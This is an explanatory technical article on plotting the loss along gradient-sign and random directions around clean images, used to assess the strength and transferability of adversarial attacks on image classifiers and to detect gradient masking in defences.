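# Plotting the loss around clean images to judge the strength and transferability of adversarial attacks on image classifiers

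## Image classifiers, attacks and the loss around a clean image

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial attack looks for a small change to the image that makes the classifier return the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found one for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

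Researchers can study the weakness by starting at the unaltered picture, moving away from it in a chosen direction, and plotting how badly the classifier does along the way. A single curve takes a few dozen runs of the classifier. The plots are used to judge whether an attack works well, and whether a defence has removed the adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

### From pixels to loss

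A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, $x$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, has 784 numbers, and a colour picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. The unmodified picture is called the clean image.

From $x$ the network computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. Logits can be any size and sign, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

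$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss compares those probabilities with the true label $y$. It is

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

which is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right class and grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. The probability of "cat" is then 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If small changes to the pixels move the logits to 2.5, 3 and 0, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.37, the loss rises to 1.0, and the predicted label changes to "dog". A loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, guarantees a correct label because the true class then has more than half the probability. With ten classes, a loss above $\log 10$, about 2.3, guarantees a wrong label. Between these two values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the label is correct.

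The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise for each pixel value if that value alone increased. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes it from the gradient used in training, $\nabla_\theta L$. Training uses $\nabla_\theta L$ to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ and lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses $\nabla_x L$ to adjust the image and raise the loss.

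### Attacks within a budget

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into uniform grey, which nothing can classify. The usual limit is a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

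The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Very close to the clean image, the loss is approximately linear, so each pixel changes the loss by its slope times its shift. Under that approximation, the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The signs of these moves form a vector of +1s and −1s called the gradient-sign direction. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the same arithmetic explained why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more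 than $\varepsilon$.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings back any pixel that has moved outside the budget or the range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. The extra steps make the attack much stronger. When Gomes attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in 2022 with a budget of 8/255, the network classified 28% of the images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. PGD is still widely used. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran it for several hundred steps against a defence that adds random noise to its input.

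FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only partial information, sometimes only the labels the model returns. Attackers who lack the gradients often create adversarial examples on a different model, the surrogate, and then use them on the model they want to fool, the target. (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the terms "substitute" and "oracle" for these two models.) The transfer rate is the share of examples made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies.

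A model's error rate on adversarial images made to fool another model can overstate transfer, because the model may also misclassify the unaltered images. In the 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, one linear classifier misclassified 23.8% of the digits altered to fool a small neural network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided this problem by using only images that all five of their models classified correctly before alteration.

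On the defending side, the method with the best record is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images in place of clean ones, or alongside them. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ is its budget. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack, and the network's robustness depends on which one. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with FGSM in 2017, it scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. When they trained it with PGD, it scored 45.8% against PGD. Later versions did better, and the best of eleven published defences that Gomes tested in 2022 scored 61.5% under AutoAttack, an off-the-shelf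 suite of strong attacks. As of November 2026, most researchers still regard adversarial training as the state-of-the-art defence, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026).

The network with 95.1% and 0.0% is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. In its experiments, one adversarially trained model misclassified 10.12% of the examples when attacked directly, but 38.54% when the examples were made on a surrogate without access to the model's gradients. An attacker with more knowledge of the model should do better, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern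 in 2024, when examples made on a simplified copy of a defence were more effective than a direct attack on the defence.

Masking can be deliberate or accidental. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced a common form of it to operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

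### Where the plots came from

The earliest of these plots showed class scores instead of the loss. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues took a network trained on MNIST and a single image of a 4, moved the image forwards and backwards along its gradient-sign direction, and recorded all ten logits. Each logit formed a line of straight segments. The logit for "4" was highest only in a narrow band around the clean image. Outside that band, a wrong class had the highest logit over a long stretch.

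Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as pockets that are hard to hit by random sampling, but the plot suggested broad regions that an attacker can reach by moving in roughly the right direction. The plot covered only one image and one network. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found a less regular case in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One photograph's label switched between right and wrong several times along a straight line. The most thorough recent measurements support broad regions. Paiton and colleagues followed up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, and found that the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions.

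The loss can curve even when the logits change linearly. With two classes, and a gap $g$ between the logit of the true class and that of its rival, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$. It stays near zero while the true class is well ahead, bends upward as the rival catches up, and then grows almost in proportion to the rival's lead. A plot of logits and a plot of loss can therefore look different for the same image and direction.

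Liu and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional plane around a photograph of an anemone fish. One direction was the gradient of VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet network, at that photograph, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used the gradient's sign. The other was a random direction perpendicular to the first. They coloured each point by the label a network gave it. They did this for five networks on the same plane and found that the networks' boundaries lay close together, although their gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow drew similar maps at about the same time, with an adversarial direction on the horizontal axis and a perpendicular one on the vertical axis. These are called "church window plots" because the blocks of colour resemble stained glass. They also appear in *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples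 Generation and Detection* (2018), with four random perpendicular directions for each adversarial one, and in *DeepAdversaries* (2021), on images of galaxies.

A map of labels shows where the boundary is, but not whether the loss gradient, which FGSM and PGD follow, points towards it. From 2017 on, researchers plotted the loss itself. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, plotted a loss surface to expose masked gradients in an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and Mądry and colleagues plotted loss curves running from clean images to the matching adversarial examples.

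The loss plot has since become a routine check on new defences, though papers differ widely in how much they rely on it. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) presents a smooth surface as additional evidence against gradient masking, but calls that evidence "weak". In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the plot as their first test and found a surface so spiky that plain gradient-following was unlikely to work on it. *DRIFT* (2025) also treats a smooth surface as a sign of unmasked gradients, but it plots the loss along two random directions, so the plane leaves out the direction an attack would take.

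The choice of axes matters because classifiers respond very differently to random and adversarial changes. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced another network's accuracy to zero. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues confirmed by measurement that the decision boundary is much farther away in random directions than in adversarial ones. Paiton and colleagues added in 2026 that the boundary also curves more sharply in adversarial directions. A random direction is therefore useful as a baseline on the plot, but it is little guide on its own to what an attacker could do. The baseline is often a random sign direction, a vector of +1s and −1s chosen by coin flips.

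### Two questions for one plot

People usually draw these plots to find out whether an attack is strong against a particular model. The attack's success rate isn't enough to judge this, because an attack that fails on 95% of images may be poor, or the model may be robust. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues shows how different these two cases can be. The loss around the clean image gives some independent evidence, since it shows how much the loss rises along the attack's direction and whether it rises steadily or climbs and falls back.

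It is harder to judge from the plot whether the examples will also fool another model, because that model isn't in it. Someone with access to the target can add it, as Liu and colleagues did with their five networks and as Mądry and colleagues did by drawing the loss of a second network along the same line. In a real black-box attack, the attacker has only the surrogate, whose curves are the same whatever the target is, even though transfer rates vary between targets. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues made one set of examples on a small network and tried it on five other models, which misclassified between 2.7% and 38.2% of the set. The range was narrower in the 2016 ImageNet tests by Liu and colleagues, where one-step examples made on VGG-16 fooled the other four networks at rates from 80% to 93%, though these examples changed the pixels much more than CIFAR-10 work usually allows.

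## How to draw the plot

A loss plot needs a trained classifier, a clean image $x$, its label $y$ and two directions. Let $s$ be the gradient-sign direction and $r$ the second direction. The height of the loss surface at displacement $(a, b)$ is

$$f(a, b) = L(x + a\,s + b\,r,\; y).$$

Where $b = 0$, this is the loss curve along the gradient-sign direction. Where $a = 0$, it is the loss curve along $r$. In pseudocode:

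```
g = gradient of L(x, y) with respect to x
s = sign(g)                          # once, at the clean image
r = random vector of +1s and -1s     # once
for a in grid_a:
    for b in grid_b:
        x_ab = clip(x + a*s + b*r, 0, 1)
        f[a, b] = L(x_ab, y)
        label[a, b] = class predicted for x_ab
```

The code computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and then holds $s$ fixed. If it computed a new gradient at every grid point, the points would no longer lie on a straight line, and a dip in the curve could come from a change of direction instead of the shape of the loss. Holding $s$ fixed also puts the FGSM example on the plot, at $(\varepsilon, 0)$.

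Papers don't always state the formula in full. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) plots such surfaces for an ImageNet defence. Its caption gives the height as $\mathrm{loss}(x \cdot r_1 + y \cdot r_2)$, where $x$ and $y$ are now the two displacements. The surrounding text mentions a starting image, but the formula omits it, so code that followed the formula literally would put the loss of an all-black image at the centre of every plot. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) gives the complete version, $x^* = x + \epsilon_1 \delta_1 + \epsilon_2 \delta_2$, where $x$ is the clean image. Checking that $f(0, 0)$ equals the loss on the clean image catches this mistake in code.

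### The second direction

The usual choice for $r$ is a random sign vector. It changes every pixel by the same amount as $s$ does, so the two curves show the loss for perturbations of equal size at each displacement. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, started their attack from random signs because these move the image farther from the clean one than uniform or Gaussian noise. Uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a root-mean-square size of only $0.58\,\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for random signs, so if it were the baseline, part of the gap between the two curves would come from the shorter step.

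A random sign vector is already almost perpendicular to $s$. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(s, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i r_i,$$

and each product $s_i r_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average of $n$ such coin flips has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. (As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the expected dot product is zero for any fixed vector and any noise with zero mean.) A CIFAR-10 image has $n = 3{,}072$, so the typical cosine is about 0.018, which is one degree away from a right angle. For MNIST it is 0.036, and for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is 0.0026.

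To make $r$ exactly perpendicular to $s$, one can subtract from $r$ its component along $s$, $(r \cdot s / n)\,s$. The entries of $r$ then differ slightly from ±1, typically by 0.018 on CIFAR-10. It is neater to pick half of the pixels at random, copy the sign of $s$ there, and use the opposite sign everywhere else. This also gives a vector perpendicular to $s$, but one that still moves every pixel by the same amount. Both methods change the plot very little, and the original random vector is good enough for most purposes.

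Adding the two sign vectors moves a pixel by $a + b$ where $s$ and $r$ agree and by $a - b$ where they disagree. At the corner $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, about half of the pixels have therefore moved by $2\varepsilon$, twice the budget, and the rest haven't moved at all. The points within the budget form a diamond, $|a| + |b| \le \varepsilon$, which covers only half of the square with sides from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. It helps to draw the diamond on the surface, because an attacker can't reach a peak near a corner of the square.

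Random directions are a baseline, and they seldom pass near an adversarial example. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that a network's gradient was misleading, so for the second axis they used the signed gradient of another network whose adversarial examples were known to fool the first. The plane then contained both the direction of the network's own gradient and a direction in which the loss actually rose. This method needs a second model, and the caption should give the cosine between the two vectors because it may not be small.

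Zhang and colleagues put a known adversarial direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. This suits a defence whose gradients are too noisy to give a useful $s$, but it requires an adversarial example already found by other means. High loss at the far end of the adversarial axis is therefore expected, and only the loss surface between the clean image and that point is informative.

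A noisy gradient can also be averaged. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses as its first axis the mean gradient over ten copies of the image with a little Gaussian noise added. The second axis is the part of the raw gradient perpendicular to that mean. Because both axes come from gradients, a separate random curve is needed for comparison.

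### Scale, clipping and range

The meaning of a displacement depends on how the direction vector is scaled. Along a sign vector, a displacement of 8/255 changes every pixel value by 8/255. If the vector instead has Euclidean length 1, 8/255 is the Euclidean length of the whole move. A sign vector over $n$ pixel values has length $\sqrt{n}$, about 55 for CIFAR-10, so the two conventions differ by that factor. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

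Equal pixel change is the natural scale for attacks with a per-pixel budget. Equal Euclidean length makes more sense when one axis is the raw gradient, whose entries vary in size. At a fixed length, the raw gradient gives the fastest initial rise in loss, but it may change some pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$. To handle this, Liu and colleagues (2016) reported the root-mean-square pixel change for both kinds of step. For a sign vector, this equals the distance each pixel moves, as long as no pixel leaves its valid range.

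The units vary from paper to paper. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses steps of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. In *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), one unit is a full FGSM step, which is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 3/255 on a set of greyscale medical images. Two surfaces that look alike may therefore cover very different distances, so the caption should give the unit in pixel values.

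Many networks also rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The displacement should be added before this step. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so adding 8/255 to the rescaled input changes the actual pixels by only about 2/255.

Clipping sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. FGSM and PGD examples are clipped, so a plot meant to describe those attacks should clip too, although the path is then not quite straight. The effect is largest on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is already black or white. A step along a random sign vector pushes about half of these pixels out of range, and clipping returns them to their original values. A step in the opposite direction does the same to the other half. A kink at zero on MNIST may therefore come from clipping alone, which can be checked by drawing an unclipped curve beside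 the clipped one. Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file is best left out, because it would flatten the curve within half a level of the origin, where the slope is measured.

The range should extend past $\varepsilon$ in both directions, with extra points near zero. In *SORA*, Teymourian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and found that it classified 38% of the images correctly under an FGSM step of 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. A similar network in the same paper did badly at 2/255 and −6/255 but well at −2/255 and 6/255. A plot from 0 to $\varepsilon$ would have left out half of that pattern, and one with a few widely spaced points could have left out nearly all of it.

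Tramèr and colleagues printed two surfaces, a wide one and a close-up of the region around the clean image. A single curve can show both scales if the grid is uneven. With a budget of 8/255, one might take steps of 0.25/255 between −2/255 and 2/255, then steps of 1/255 out to ±16/255. This curve needs 45 points, but a full surface on the same grid needs 2,025, so it is best to plot surfaces for only a few images.

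Liu and colleagues searched in small, even steps rather than by bisection, because the displacements that fool a network along one line can form several separate intervals. Bisection starts with one displacement that fools the network and one that doesn't, then keeps halving the gap between them. It takes less effort but can miss some of these intervals.

### Loss, label and network mode

The network must be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each input using statistics of the whole batch. If the batch consists of grid points from one image, the loss at each point then depends on which other points are in its batch.

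The true label is the better default for computing the loss, because an attacker wants the network to be wrong about the image, not merely to change its answer. Images that the network already misclassifies then start with a high loss. If the predicted label is used instead, every image starts with a fairly low loss, and the plot measures how easily the prediction changes. The two labels are the same for correctly classified images, so the simplest policy is to plot only those and report how many images were dropped. The count matters because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks often misclassify around a fifth of clean images.

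Cross-entropy is the loss that FGSM and PGD usually climb, but it makes an awkward picture. Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it doesn't show where the label changes, and that large areas of a surface come out blank wherever the loss is low. Suppose there are two classes and the true one leads by 10 logits at one point and by 20 at another. The losses are 0.000045 and 0.000000002, and on any ordinary axis both are zero. Yu and colleagues plotted the margin instead:

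$$m(x) = z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i.$$

The margin is positive when the classifier predicts the correct label, zero on the decision boundary and negative beyond it. In the example, it falls from 20 to 10, which is easy to see on a plot. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) gives the same argument for replacing the loss with a margin.

A plot for judging an attack should show both cross-entropy and the margin. If the attack works by increasing cross-entropy, a flat stretch of cross-entropy is an obstacle for it, even where the margin falls steadily. The margin should use logits rather than probabilities, because a difference of probabilities also flattens out when the network is very confident. The margin's height is hard to compare between networks, since multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the margin by ten without changing any label. The point where the margin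 crosses zero can be compared because this scaling doesn't move it.

A good way to plot a surface is to draw it twice, coloured once by loss and once by whether the prediction is right, as You and Lee (2025) do in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*.

### From one image to many

A plot around one image is weak evidence about a network. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that the defence they examined "sometimes" made the surface bumpier, so the choice of image can decide what a reader concludes. You and Lee acknowledged that a surface around one sample gives a limited view of the dataset. They then measured the strongest curvature of the loss at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and compared the averages between training methods. A single image may be an especially poor guide to a network that has had ordinary training. When Teymourian and colleagues drew surfaces for three datasets in 2026,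 the distortions around clean images after ordinary training had no consistent pattern.

A better figure draws the individual curves in a faint colour, with their mean and spread on top. The caption should state the number of images and how they were chosen, preferably at random. The individual curves are needed because averaging can hide their features. If ten images each have a narrow spike in loss, but at ten different displacements, their mean shows only a low plateau. The mean is also sensitive to outliers, since cross-entropy has no upper limit. Ninety-nine images with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 20 average 0.3, three times the typical value. The median and the middle 80% of curves are safer summaries.

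Vivek and Babu drew average loss against perturbation size for FGSM and PGD on the same axes. The FGSM plot is an average of loss curves in the sense used here, because all the FGSM examples for an image lie on one straight line. PGD may end up in a different direction for each perturbation size, so its plot isn't an average of such curves. It is a useful reference for how high the loss can go, but its slope doesn't show how the loss changes along any single direction.

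Alongside the loss, the figure should show the share of images fooled at each displacement. Near 50%, the margin of error for this share is about ±3 points with 1,000 images and ±10 points with 100. A second line can show the share fooled at that displacement or any smaller one. The two lines differ when some images are fooled at one displacement but classified correctly at a larger one. The FGSM-trained network in *SORA* misclassified 62% of images at 3/255 and only 9% at 5/255, so at least 53% were wrong at the smaller displacement and right again at the larger one. The second line still counts these images as fooled at 5/255, because an attacker may stop at 3/255.

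Each image also needs several random directions, such as ten sign vectors, to separate the variation between directions from the variation between images. With 1,000 images, ten random directions plus the gradient-sign direction for each, and 45 points per curve, the plot takes 495,000 runs of the classifier. That is about the same as testing it fifty times on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

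### Models with built-in randomness

Some defences add noise to the input or choose a random transformation each time they run. The loss at a single point is then a random number, and a plot made in the ordinary way mixes the shape of the loss with the luck of the draw. The quantity to plot is an average,

$$\hat f(a, b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\omega_k}(x + a\,s + b\,r,\; y),$$

where $\omega_k$ stands for all the random choices the model makes on run $k$. The same draws $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_K$ should serve at every grid point. The *DRIFT* surface, for instance, uses 128 shared draws.

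Suppose the loss at a fixed image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 128 runs then has a standard error of 0.044, and if two neighbouring points use separate random draws, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.063. On a fine grid the true difference may be only 0.01, so a smooth loss would look rough. If both points use the same draws, much of the noise cancels in the difference. Resetting the random seed before each batch isn't always enough, because most software gives each image within a batch its own noise.

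Shared draws can make the surface look smooth for one particular set of random choices, so it is wise to repeat the plot with a fresh set. Zhang and colleagues drew the surface of one defence in three ways. With the randomness left on, the surface was full of large spikes. With one fixed draw, it was much smoother but still had a deep local minimum. With the loss averaged over many runs, the broad shape was stable and small spikes remained. Comparing the plots shows that the large spikes came from the randomness, while the minimum under the fixed draw came from the network and its processing.

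The gradient also needs to be averaged over the runs before its sign is taken. Taking signs first would discard the size of the gradient on each run, so a pixel whose gradient is slightly negative on most runs but strongly positive on a few could get a −1 even though its average gradient is positive. The rule about plotting only correctly classified images also needs adjusting, because the network may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Zhang and colleagues kept every image in their attacks for this reason. A plot can also include every image and show the share of runs that end in a wrong label.

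### Drawing errors

Automatic axis scales cause the most misleading pictures. Plotting software stretches the vertical axis or colour scale to fit the data, so a surface that rises by 0.00005 can look as steep as one that rises by 5. The loss in the *DRIFT* plot varies by only about 0.00004 to 0.00005 over the whole square. Readers can detect this from the tick labels, if the figure has any. Networks shown side by side should share one vertical axis that starts at zero, with horizontal lines at $\log 2$ and at $\log k$ for $k$ classes. Between these lines, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the predicted label is correct.

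The *DRIFT* plot also combines unit-length directions with a range meant for pixels. Its two random directions have length 1, and the displacements run from −3/255 to 3/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, the largest step along either axis changes a typical pixel by less than a hundredth of one grey level. The loss of almost any network looks flat at that distance. Multiplying the range by $\sqrt{n}$, here 388, corrects the scale. To catch the error beforehand, one can run the same code on an ordinarily trained network that FGSM is known to fool. If the curve along $s$ is also flat for that network, the plot is wrong.

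You can't tell from the plot that a grid is too coarse, because the software joins the points with a clean line. If Teymourian and colleagues had tested their FGSM-trained network only at 5/255 and 9/255, they would have missed the drop to 38% at 3/255. The way to check is to halve the spacing and redraw the curve. If a new peak or dip appears, the spacing was too wide and needs halving again.

A curve that is exactly horizontal along $s$ usually means that $s$ is zero. One cause, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is a softmax so saturated that the computed loss and its gradient are both zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image never moves and the classifier looks perfectly robust. One line of code can check for this by counting the zeros in $s$. Computing the gradient from the margin, or in higher numerical precision, often recovers a nonzero direction.

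Mistakes in the size of the step are harder to see, and experts make them too. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget. They corrected it and now recommend saving the altered images to disk and testing them with a separate script. A plot can be checked in a similar way, by saving the image at displacement $\varepsilon$, subtracting the clean one, and confirming that the largest difference is $\varepsilon$.

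## What slope and height mean in theory

Close to the clean image the loss is nearly a tilted plane, so the gradient there fixes how steeply each curve on the plot should start. Let $g$ be that gradient, with one entry $g_i$ for each of the $n$ pixel values. A small change $\delta$ to the image gives

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

A displacement $a$ in the gradient-sign direction sets $\delta_i = a\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. No product in the sum is then negative, and the loss rises by

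$$a \sum_i |g_i| = a\,\|g\|_1.$$

The slope at the origin is therefore $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the height at $\varepsilon$ should exceed the clean loss by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same rule for other budgets. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, for instance, the largest rise is that limit times $\|g\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the gradient.

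Along a random sign direction $r$, the change in loss is $a \sum_i g_i r_i$. Each $r_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the terms tend to cancel and the mean is zero. The signs are independent and $r_i^2 = 1$, so the variance is $a^2 \sum_i g_i^2$ and the standard deviation is $a\,\|g\|_2$. The loss decreases at first along about half of all random directions.

Dividing the gradient-sign slope by the typical random slope gives $\|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2$. If the gradient entries look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Then $\|g\|_1 \approx n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $\|g\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}$, so

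$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

This is about 22 for MNIST, 44 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 310 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

For gradients of other shapes, the ratio ranges from 1 to $\sqrt{n}$. It reaches the maximum, 55 for CIFAR-10, when all the entries have the same size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) describes the opposite extreme, a classifier that uses only one pixel. A random sign vector moves that pixel as far as the gradient-sign direction does, in the same or the opposite direction, so the two slopes have equal size and the ratio is 1. Real networks seem to be much closer to the Gaussian case. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods in 2018, the average $\|g\|_1$ was almost exactly proportional to the average $\|g\|_2$, with the same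 constant for every method, as they would expect if the entries behave like uncorrelated variables centred on zero. Individual images may still differ from the average, but the gradient is already in memory when one draws the plot, so it is easy to compute the actual ratio instead of assuming 44.

The slope also depends on the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that an attack's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that a network's initial weights usually shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the slope grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. In 2018 they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network on each size. The slopes grew like $\sqrt{n}$ even though the larger images contained no new information. Strong enough adversarial training removed this growth but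 reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Why random curves are flat

On a 32 by 32 image with a Gaussian-like gradient, if the loss rises by 2.2 along the gradient sign, it typically changes by only 0.05 along a random sign direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the loss starts to rise even a tenth as steeply as along the gradient sign in fewer than one in 10,000 random sign directions. A plot with ten random curves will therefore almost certainly show ten nearly flat lines, whether or not the network is easy to attack.

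This flatness does little to protect a network, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014. They trained an MNIST network on images in which every pixel had moved by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, which teaches the network to ignore random sign directions. FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise.

The same gap appears in distances to the decision boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest Euclidean distance $D$ from an image to the boundary with the distance in a random direction. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. A random unit vector in $n$ dimensions has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ along that path, so the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about $\sqrt{n}\,D$. They proved this for linear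 classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability, and extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature.

They measure that curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. For a single random direction, the theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least $5n$ times $D$, which is more than 15,000 times $D$ on CIFAR-10. This condition is severe and hard to check in 3,072 dimensions. The theory also covers an attacker who searches for the best change within the span of $m$ random directions, and predicts a distance of $\sqrt{n/m}\,D$. The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images for each, and the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

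Those tests stopped at $m = n/100$, or about 31 directions for CIFAR-10. In 2018 Franceschi and colleagues tested plain random noise, the case closest to a random curve on the plot. They fitted one constant on a linear digit classifier and used it unchanged to predict how much uniform noise VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, would tolerate. The predictions closely matched measurements on 200 photographs. For a 224 by 224 colour image, their formula implies that noise must be about 160 times as large per pixel as the smallest adversarial change before 1.5% of draws change the label. In 2026 Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was less curved in random directions than in adversarial ones, which fits this account.

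Adding more random curves changes little, because even the best combination of ten random directions on CIFAR-10 would need a step about $\sqrt{3{,}072/10} \approx 18$ times as long as the shortest possible step.

### The second-order term

The straight-line prediction leaves out curvature. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, called the Hessian. To second order, the loss curve along the gradient sign is

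$$f(a) \approx L(x, y) + a\,\|g\|_1 + \frac{a^2}{2}\, s^\top H s.$$

If $s^\top H s$ is positive, the curve bends upward and FGSM raises the loss by more than the slope predicts. If it is negative, the curve levels off and, according to the formula, peaks at $a = \|g\|_1 / |s^\top H s|$. If that peak is inside the budget, a full-sized step overshoots it.

Over many random sign vectors, the linear terms average to zero, and so do the products $r_i r_j$ for different pixels. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains, so the mean random curve is $L(x, y) + \frac{a^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}$. Curvature can therefore make the mean curve a shallow bowl or dome even though the individual slopes cancel.

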